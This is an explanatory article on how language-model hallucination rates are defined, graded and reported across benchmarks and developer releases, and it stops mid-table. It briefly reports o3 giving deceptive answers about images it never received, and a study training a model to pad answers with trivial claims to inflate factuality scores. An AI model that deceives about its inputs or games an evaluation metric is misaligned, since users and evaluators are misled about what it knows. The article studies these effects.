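# Factuality and Hallucination Scores in AI Model Releases, 2023 to 2026

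## What a hallucination rate counts and where it is published

A hallucination rate is an estimate of how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, states something false as fact. Developers publish these estimates when they release new models, and outside organisations run their own tests and rank the models. The estimates matter because people use chatbots to look things up, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published figures of this kind with GPT-4 in March 2023 and was still doing so with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

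There is no standard way to calculate a hallucination rate. Two honestly reported figures for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the questions, whether the model could search the web, and which denominator the tester used. A figure means very little without those details and a date.

### The basic terms

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

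*Factuality* is whether a model's statements about the world are true. An answer that names Michio Sugeno as the winner of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award is factual because he won it.

An answer is *grounded* if a document supplied to the model supports it, even if the answer is false. If a company's annual report misstates its revenue and a model repeats the misstatement in a summary, the summary is grounded but false.

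An *abstention* is a response that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't know." Most testers also count responses that suggest the user look up the answer online.

A *grader* is the person or, usually, the language model that marks each answer. For a question about a goal in the 2022 World Cup, the grader compares the reply "Wout Weghorst" with the reference answer and marks it correct.

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using "hallucination" for failures of both factuality and grounding. OpenAI distinguished the two in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). "Closed domain" hallucinations occurred when the model was told to use only a given text but made up extra information. "Open domain" hallucinations were false claims about the world made without reference to a particular text. GPT-4 improved on the latest GPT-3.5 model by 29 percentage points on the closed kind and 19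 points on the open kind, so the size of the improvement depended on the definition. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "factuality" and "faithfulness" errors in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They also caution that an answer may be valid but missing from the reference list, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination.

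Some researchers instead define hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues show that their mathematical results also hold under this definition. It would count a guess that happens to be true as a hallucination, whereas published scores are nearly always based on whether an answer is true and would count the same guess as correct.

A model's false claims about its own actions or inputs are a further category. When OpenAI removed all the images from a test that asks questions about images, its model o3 gave answers the company classed as deceptive 87% of the time. Many users would call those answers hallucinations, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports them in a section on deception, separately from the hallucination rates.

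### System cards, launch posts and leaderboards

The fullest figures appear in the *system card*, a technical and safety report that the developer's own staff write and publish with a model. Some developers call it a model card. It can run past 200 pages and is mainly of interest to researchers, policy specialists and the few commentators who work through each one. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes between the results on health advice and those on alignment. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, ran the new model on them, and measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The company warns that these rates are much higher than the error rate in everyday use, because it picked conversations where earlier models had gone wrong. Cards also change after publication.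 OpenAI amended this one on three dates in September 2026, once to replace health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

Some cards report the result in prose rather than in a chart. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that when answering factual questions without outside sources, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. This summary is more informative than a hallucination rate alone because it separates what the model knows from how readily it answers.

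The developer also writes the *launch post*, a public announcement for customers and journalists that is much shorter than the system card and usually includes a table of headline scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. Anthropic, announcing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, covered its alignment assessment in a short paragraph, referred readers to the system card for details and moved on to comments from customers with early access. Most of the public therefore sees a hallucination figure from the card only if the company or someone else repeats it elsewhere.

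A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models on one or more tests. The best-known current one for hallucination belongs to Artificial Analysis, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes as an independent AI benchmarking and analysis company. Its test, AA-Omniscience, asks difficult questions from professional fields such as law and medicine. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents the test as a way to help users choose a model for a particular kind of work. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis also includes two of the test's results in its general ranking of model intelligence, giving accuracy 10% of the weight and one minus the hallucination rate 5%. Newsletters report the results too. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the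 accuracy part of the test but 15th on avoiding hallucination.

### One figure from question to headline

In August 2025 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, a small model that works through a problem before it answers, compared with 75% for o4-mini, an older small model. Both rates depend on a series of choices.

OpenAI first took the questions from SimpleQA, its own set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made the set hard by including a question only if at least one of four answers from existing OpenAI models was wrong (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Every model gets a larger share wrong on such a set than on questions picked at random. The 26% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-5-thinking-mini misleads a person in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI did not present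 it as one.

A hallucination rate also depends on whether the model can search the web. OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web access. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many requests from outside developers' software do not use search, and the company wanted to reduce errors in both situations. On FActScore, a set of prompts that ask for biographies of notable people, OpenAI measured an error in about 37.7% of the factual claims in o4-mini's responses with browsing off and about 5.1% with browsing on. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, the rate fell from about 3.7% to about 1.0%. OpenAI labelled all of these "hallucination rate", though the FActScore figures count individual claims within long answers and the SimpleQA figure counts whole answers to short questions. One section of one document therefore gives three rates for o4-mini, each correct for its own test and setting: 75% on SimpleQA, 38% on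 FActScore without browsing, and 5% on FActScore with browsing.

Settings also include the tester's instructions to the model. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. OpenAI doesn't mention such an instruction beside its SimpleQA results, or give the reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Either could change how often a model abstains, and therefore its hallucination rate.

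Wei and colleagues graded SimpleQA answers with a version of ChatGPT that saw the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and marked each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under their rules, a wrong name counts as incorrect even if the model hedges ("I'm not sure, but I think..."). If the reference is 120,000 citations and the model replies "more than 50,000", that counts as not attempted, because the reply neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Others who run SimpleQA sometimes write their own rules. The grader instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, count incomplete answers as incorrect. A reply that names one of two children and admits not knowing the other could therefore be not attempted under Wei's rules and incorrect under these.

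The wording of such instructions can affect how many answers a grader mislabels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini as a grader with several prompts. On answers from the same source, the model mislabeled 119 with one prompt and 56 with another.

OpenAI calculated the hallucination rate by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions asked, though it did not say so outright. Its card describes SimpleQA as a test that "measures model accuracy for attempted answers", which suggests dividing by attempted answers only, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from the same month, has the same description. But GPT-5-thinking-mini's accuracy of 22% and hallucination rate of 26% sum to 48%, and they would have to sum to 100% if both were shares of attempted answers. The model abstained on the remaining 52% of questions.

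OpenAI also chose how to label the scores and which models to compare. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 listed a "hallucination rate" of 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. A month later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, called the same figures the "error rate" and added a row for abstentions. The post compared only these two small models. The gap between the larger models was much smaller: in the August card, GPT-5-thinking had 55% right and 40% wrong, while o3 had 54% right and 46% wrong. OpenAI called this a slight improvement. The small models were a sensible choice for a post about abstention, but someone who read only the post could easily take the drop from 75% to 26% as typical of the whole GPT-5 family.

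### The formulas, worked through on two models

Most question-and-answer tests sort responses into at most four categories: correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstention. Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the number of responses in each, so the total number of questions is *N* = *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*. SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers, so *p* is zero there.

Accuracy and the three wrong shares each take one division. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy, *c*/*N*, and accuracy on attempted questions, *c*/(*c* + *i*). The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so the F-score equals 2 / (*N*/*c* + (*c* + *i*)/*c*). Since *N* = *c* + *i* + *a*, this simplifies to 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*).

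OpenAI's September 2025 post compares GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly and abstained on 52, while o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 incorrectly and abstained on 1.

| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong share of all questions | *i* / *N* | 26% | 75% |
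| Wrong share of answers given | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N* | −4 | −51 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*) | 30% | 24% |

Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. Every other line puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, by margins that run from modest to overwhelming.

o4-mini's lead in accuracy is small. On a test of 4,326 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.6 percentage points. OpenAI's own figures for o4-mini differ by about that much between two documents from August 2025, with 23.4% in the gpt-oss card and 24% in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its comparison values for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from earlier publications. The safest reading is that the two models knew about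 the same number of answers. A ranking by accuracy still puts o4-mini first and does not show that it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The models differed mostly in how often they answered. Per 100 questions, the newer one had 2 fewer right answers, 49 fewer wrong ones and 51 more abstentions. One cannot tell from these totals whether it abstained on exactly the questions that o4-mini got wrong, but the pattern is what one would expect from a model with much the same knowledge that had stopped guessing. That is a real gain for users, but a "lower hallucination rate" can reflect either less guessing or more knowledge.

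The three wrong shares are useful for different purposes. A company that wants to know how many false statements a system will produce over a thousand queries needs the wrong share of all questions. A person deciding whether to believe an answer needs the wrong share of answers given. Terven and colleagues use the standard terms from selective prediction research, "selective risk" for the wrong share of answers given and "coverage" for the share of questions the model attempts. Multiplying the two gives the wrong share of all questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% of the questions and got 54% of those wrong, so it gave wrong answers to 26% of all questions. A developer can lower that 26% by improving the model's answers or by having it answer fewer questions.

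The share of non-correct responses is the least intuitive of the three. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* labels it "hallucination rate", and it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so correct answers are left out of the calculation. On version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led the leaderboard with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two implies wrong answers on about 12% of questions, or roughly 13% of the answers it gave. But only 21% of its responses were not correct, so its hallucination rate by this definition was about 57% (12 out of 21). On the same leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. That means about 92% of its non-correct responses were abstentions or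 partial answers, but it doesn't show how many questions the model could answer.

Both combined scores depend on a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer and adds one for a correct answer. Wei and colleagues describe a general version in which the tester picks the penalty, and suggest nine points as an example. With that penalty, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. The exact penalty hardly affects the ranking of the two small OpenAI models. o4-mini's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, but its rate of wrong answers is 49 percentage points higher, so any penalty above 2/49, about 0.04 of a point, puts GPT-5-thinking-mini first.

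A wrong answer adds twice as much as an abstention to the F-score's denominator, which is why the two models are only 6 points apart on it. One advantage of the F-score over the net score and the wrong shares is that a model that abstained on every question would get zero, the worst possible F-score. Its net score would also be zero, but that is higher than both −4 and −51. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in their first results such a model would have come fourth out of 36.

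### From a measure to a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what people chose it for. A developer who trains and selects models for one line of the table above may get a better number without making the models' statements true more often.

Three separate claims about published hallucination scores need to be checked against evidence. The first, made by critics of current testing, including some at OpenAI, is that scoring rules and competition for rank distort the scores, because most rankings use accuracy, and a model that guesses scores higher on accuracy than one that abstains. The second is that developers report selectively, publishing the tests, settings and comparisons that make a new model look good and omitting the rest. The third is that publishing the scores gave developers a reason to reduce hallucinations and so made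 their models more accurate. This claim is the hardest to establish, because a published rate can also fall when a model abstains more, when it gains access to the web or when the developer switches to another test, even if the model knows nothing new.

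## The tests behind the scores and how answers are graded

All three claims depend on what the tests can measure. Some public tests ask short questions that a model must answer from memory. Others have the model write a long answer, which a grader checks claim by claim. Still others give the model a document or a search engine to work from. Developers also run private tests that outsiders cannot repeat, such as OpenAI's PersonQA and Anthropic's 100Q-Hard.

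The launch scores in this table all come from models that are now about a year old or older.

| Test | Maker and date | Size | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | University of Washington and others, May 2023 | Biographies of 183 people | 71.5% of claims supported (PerplexityAI) |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI, October 2024 | 4,326 questions | 43% correct, F-score 45% (o1-preview) |
| FACTS Grounding | Google, December 2024 | 1,719 requests with documents | 83.6% of responses (Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental) |
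| SimpleQA Verified | Google, September 2025 | 1,000 questions | 55% correct, F-score 56% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| FACTS Benchmark Suite | Google, December 2025 | About 7,200 prompts in four parts | 68.8%, average of the parts (Gemini 3 Pro) |

### Short questions answered from memory

Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA (2021) around common misconceptions, so a model fails a question when it repeats a falsehood that many people believe. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the older tests that modern models have saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

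SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, tests recall of obscure facts. For example, models must name the US television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV). The question writers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, had to ask for a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. They had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right if they only asked where. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed.

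The trainers kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model got wrong, but the launch results suggest that the set was also hard for other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used to select the questions, got 29% right, compared with 38% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of that gap arose because Claude left 35% of the questions unanswered, while GPT-4o left only 1%. By September 2025 the highest F-score that Haas and colleagues measured on SimpleQA was 55%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

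Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, found several faults in SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions. Many of the original questions came from the same web pages or were near copies of one another. For example, 119 were about when a Colombian municipality was founded. The researchers kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and reduced the number of questions on the most common topics and with the most common answer types, such as dates. They also removed 809 questions because the source websites use settings that restrict how AI companies can use their content. This step was unrelated to accuracy but removed far more questions than the check for bad answers did.

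The check of the reference answers matters most for published scores. Haas and colleagues compared each answer with its source pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. They corrected some answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. SimpleQA's original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so the grader would mark 8,333 wrong for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference was 8,282. The new version accepts any answer from 8,199 to 8,365.

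These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4% with no change to the model. The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%. Average scores on the old and new versions are almost the same only because removing these easy questions offset the gains from the repairs.

Individual models' scores changed more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, which probably explains part of GPT-4o's loss. A difference of this size between a SimpleQA score and a SimpleQA Verified score may therefore come from the change of test.

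The new grading instructions also count a reply as not attempted if it lists several possible names without settling on one, so a model can no longer gain by listing its guesses. Haas and colleagues warn that models with search tools get nearly everything right on the new set, which makes it useful only for testing memory.

Accuracy on short questions also doesn't guarantee accuracy in longer writing. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked once on their own and once inside a longer request. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy depended on where in the longer request a question came, and a wrong answer made another wrong answer more likely.

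### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer loses most of the information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later tests have adapted. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and scored each biography in three steps.

1. **Split the text.** A grader breaks each sentence into short claims that carry one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such claims on average.
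2. **Check each claim.** A grader looks for the claim in the English Wikipedia and labels it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.
3. **Compute the score.** The score of one biography is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A model's FActScore is the average over the biographies that it agreed to write.

People first did these steps by hand, which cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated them. One language model splits the text into claims, a search program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second language model uses those passages to label each claim true or false.

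Human graders gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score depended heavily on which people it was asked about, falling from about 80% for the most widely mentioned to 16% for the most obscure.

FActScore counts both unsupported and irrelevant claims against a model, so subtracting the score from 100 can overstate the hallucination rate. For PerplexityAI, this would give 28.5%, but only about 12% of its claims lacked support. Another 16% were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person.

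The score also depends on how finely a grader splits the text into claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts, all of which must be true. If a model got only the year wrong, the sentence would score zero under this rule, but two out of three if the grader split it into three claims.

FActScore was designed for biographies. In March 2024 another team published LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 that call for long answers about objects and concepts in 38 topics. The same team's grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses FActScore's instructions to split an answer into claims and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question and looks up the rest on Google. A language model then decides whether the search results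 support each claim. SAFE can therefore check claims that Wikipedia does not cover.

Song and colleagues found that SAFE listed trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and turned a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so one fact could count four times. SAFE also threw out some claims it could have checked. Three people compared SAFE's lists with those from Song and colleagues' own method and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

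FActScore rewards short answers. A model that writes down only the three things it is sure of gets 100%. SAFE's authors dealt with this by adding a measure of how much the answer covers. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *C* the number of all claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

- precision *P* = *S* / *C*
- recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*
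- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

Testers choose *K* in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that type of prompt. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison.

This example shows how easy true claims affect both scores. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, 12 true and 8 false, and *K* is 30. The model then adds 20 statements that nobody could dispute, such as that the subject was a person, was born and had a career.

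| Answer | True claims | False claims | Error rate | F1@K, with *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 40% | 48% |
| Original plus 20 easy claims | 32 | 8 | 20% | 89% |
| Three safe claims only | 3 | 0 | 0% | 18% |

The padding halves the error rate, but the answer still contains the same eight false claims. With 60 easy claims, the error rate would be 10%. F1@K penalises the very short answer, as its designers intended, but it rewards padding more than precision alone does, because each easy claim raises both precision and recall.

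*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can learn to do this. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of trivial statements. Its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%, and its score under SAFE's claim checks rose from 61.7% to 84.8%. A version trained to repeat and paraphrase safe facts reached 78.0% on FActScore. Even GPT-2, a much more primitive model, scored 82.2% with trivial statements. The paper proposes a filter that ignores trivial claims and any claim that another one already implies. With the filter on, Mistral's trivial biographies scored 36.2% and its ordinary ones 49.6%.

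Ordinary text contains much less padding. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same filter to model-written biographies that nobody had tuned to inflate the score. Most FActScores changed by less than two points, although one way of splitting the text produced a drop of almost four. The weakness therefore matters most when a developer trains a model to raise the score, but it can also affect comparisons between models that write long answers and models that write short ones. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims per answer and the abstention rate with every FActScore. They found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally precise, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

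### Answers from a document or a search

Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether a model sticks to a document it is given. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request about it and an instruction to answer using only the document. In one example, the document covers federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" People wrote the requests, and Jacovi, Wang and colleagues excluded any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The test is broader than Vectara's, which covers only summaries.

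Three language models from different companies judge each response, and a response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim. A model's score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the judges. A response with 30 grounded claims and one invented detail gets the same mark as an entirely invented response, so these scores are not comparable with FActScore's percentages of claims.

Under such a rule, the safest response is one that says almost nothing. If a user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. That reply doesn't contradict the document, but it is useless because it gives no specific reasons. Jacovi and colleagues therefore also have the judges rate whether the response adequately addresses the request. If all three rate it inadequate, the response counts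 as inaccurate.

In the first results, this rule lowered scores by up to about five points and changed the leader. Gemini 1.5 Flash had been first with 85.8% but fell to 82.9%, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental at 83.6%. The rule excludes a response only if every judge finds it inadequate, so it removes only the worst evasions.

A year later Google put FACTS Grounding into a larger set, the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It has three other parts:

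- **Parametric** has 2,104 short questions for a model to answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contains every answer, and five open models all failed every question.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions that usually take several searches to answer. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom it identifies only by nationality and by the Games and bouts in which they took part. Every model uses the same search engine, so the test compares how well they search and not which engine they have.
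- **Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions about images. People wrote a list of essential facts for each. A response has to cover the essential facts and must not contradict anything on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model described a mural and covered all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place.

Google keeps about half the prompts private, and Kaggle, its data science platform, runs all the tests. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions.

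The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts, and a model's scores on those parts can differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at launch with 68.8%, scored 84% on Search and 46% on Multimodal. It scored 69% on Grounding, five points less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 31% of the memory questions and 73% of the search questions correctly. Someone choosing a model to work with company documents would learn more from the Grounding scores than from the overall ranking.

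Google's models took the top two places on Google's test, which the company's models also helped to build and grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers for Parametric, which people then checked, and it is the only grader for that part. Cheng and colleagues compared its grading with that of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the rankings stayed the same. Search may be biased against Gemini models, because the researchers removed questions that particular Gemini models could already answer. Neither effect looks large enough to explain a lead of almost seven points over the next model, but only a similar test built by an outside group without Gemini could settle the question.

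The suite's Grounding prompts are the same as in 2024, but Google changed the judges and their instructions. The highest score was 83.6% with the old judges and 74.2% with the new ones, even though a newer model earned the lower score. A reader who compared the two scores directly would wrongly conclude that models had become worse at using documents.

### How reliable the graders and answer keys are

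OpenAI's checks on SimpleQA give a way to estimate the highest score a perfect model could get. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 random questions from the finished set to a third trainer, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were correct and 13 were the trainer's mistakes. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the reference answers. For example, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Based on these 28, OpenAI puts the error rate of the answer key at about 3%.

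Someone who made no mistakes would therefore have scored about 95.7% on these questions. About three quarters of the apparent errors (43 out of 56) were faults in the test, not mistakes by the person taking it. Such faults hardly matter when the best models score around 55%, but they matter a great deal for a model with web access that gets nearly everything right, because they may account for most of its remaining "errors".

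The estimate assumes that the grader never marked a wrong answer as correct. Wei and colleagues also read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two, though they say they did not study this formally.

The work on SimpleQA Verified points to more faults than OpenAI found. When Haas and colleagues compared sources for the 1,218 questions they had left, they removed 145, or 12%, because the answers were ambiguous or in conflict. This share may be higher than OpenAI's 3% because they had favoured questions that several good models got wrong, and a well-informed model will always be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong. Any test that selects questions by model failure will collect bad questions unless people check them afterwards. For Parametric, three people checked every question and answer.

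Judging a long response against a document is much harder than comparing two short answers. Jacovi et al. and Cheng et al. compared their judges' verdicts with human verdicts. The shares for the 2025 judges in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that Cheng et al. report.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
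| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 84% | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 87% | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 76% | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 72% | 32% | 27% |

These five judges agreed with people 72% to 87% of the time, but four of them did worse than a judge that passed every response would have. Because most responses in both samples were grounded, such a judge would have agreed with people about 85% of the time in the first sample and 79% in the second. The researchers knew that raw agreement was a poor guide, so they chose judges and instructions using a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Even so, the chosen judges missed between a third and slightly more than half of the ungrounded responses.

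If these error rates held for every model, a model that never strayed from the document would have scored about 89% with the 2024 judges and about 78% with the 2025 judges. On that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% is close to the 78% maximum, and judge errors account for most of the 26 points it lost.

The 2024 error rates also imply that a model with an ungrounded claim in every response would still score about 45%, so the differences between models are probably larger than they look. This calculation is rough because the first sample had only about 60 ungrounded responses and the second about 70. The rates must also vary from model to model, because OpenAI's o3 scored 36% in 2025, below the 42% that the second set of rates would give a model that failed every time.

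Judges also tend to score their own output higher. Jacovi and colleagues found that the three 2024 judges rated their own responses about 3 percentage points higher on average than other models' responses. Averaging over three companies' judges reduces the effect. The 2025 version has two judges, one from Google and one from OpenAI, so any bias towards those companies' models would put other companies' models at a disadvantage.

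Even the human judgments that serve as the standard for claim-by-claim scores are uncertain. Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of their data, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model wrote the text. When Song and colleagues asked three people to judge 50 claims using Google results, all three agreed on 82% of them.

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' measure, counts a claim as unsupported if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. In the sample of 320 claims they labeled, the search results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, often because the claim was too vague or no page mentioned the exact point. A low VeriScore therefore shows mainly that a search could not settle many of the claims, so the unsupported share is not a hallucination rate.

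Automatic graders add their own errors, which can cancel out in an average. Min and colleagues report an automatic FActScore within 2 points of the human one, but they needed different graders for different models. A grader built on the open model LLaMA was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. One built on ChatGPT was off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI and 6.8 for ChatGPT. Without human labels, a tester would not know which grader to trust. Both graders put the three human-scored models in the right order, and their scores for 12 models and a set of human-written biographies were almost perfectly correlated with each other. The automatic score is therefore fairly safe for ranking models but less safe for estimating how many claims are false.

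More recent graders still have the problem. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a response describes the right person or thing, then whether it states particular facts correctly. Its automatic grader agreed with people 79% of the time at the first stage and 88% at the second. On the FACTS suite's image questions, the judge's count of essential facts correlated only moderately with the human count (0.64, where 1 would be perfect).

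Grader errors of a few points mattered little in 2023, when about a third of ChatGPT's claims lacked support, but they are a serious problem at the error rates developers now report. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini got 3.7% of claims wrong on the FActScore prompts without browsing and 1.0% with it. Both figures are lower than the share of claims on which Min's human graders disagreed with each other. OpenAI's grader may well be more consistent than they were, but at these rates a slightly stricter or more lenient grader could change a model's error rate by more than the gap between that model and its nearest competitor.

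## Factuality figures in OpenAI's releases, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 51% for o3, then its strongest reasoning model. Eight months later it reported rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five subject areas. Most of the difference comes from the test, though the models also improved. OpenAI had o3 answer SimpleQA's obscure questions from memory and scored each answer as a whole. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it used typical ChatGPT prompts, allowed web search, and scored individual claims.

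In August 2025, OpenAI moved from question sets to prompts taken from ChatGPT conversations, and by 2026 it was testing mainly on conversations in which an earlier model had made a mistake. The newer tests are closer to what people use ChatGPT for, but they make it hard to compare figures between releases.

### GPT-4

OpenAI published its first factuality figures, for answers given without search, with GPT-4 in March 2023. One was a score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5 until OpenAI fine-tuned the model on people's ratings of its answers. It then scored about 60%, well ahead of GPT-3.5. Most of the gain therefore came from this fine-tuning, and little from the larger model's extra knowledge.

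OpenAI measured GPT-4's 19-point gain over GPT-3.5 on open-domain hallucinations with an internal test, using questions it had written to provoke errors in nine areas, including history, science, code and business. The launch post described the same gain as 40%. Both figures are correct if GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, but a reader who took "40%" to mean percentage points would have thought the gain was about twice as large as it was.

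OpenAI's hallucination results for o1, o3 and GPT-5 include neither test, so its own figures don't allow a direct comparison between GPT-4 and these later models.

### PersonQA and the rise with o3

For the next generation of models, OpenAI used SimpleQA and PersonQA, a private set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI designed PersonQA to draw out hallucinations. Both tests measure accuracy and hallucination rate.

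OpenAI published the system card for o1, its first full-size reasoning model, in December 2024. It released GPT-4.5, a very large model that answers without a reasoning step, in February 2025, and o3 and o4-mini that April. The table gives the figures OpenAI published with GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, all for models without web search.

| Release | Model | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, wrong | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong |
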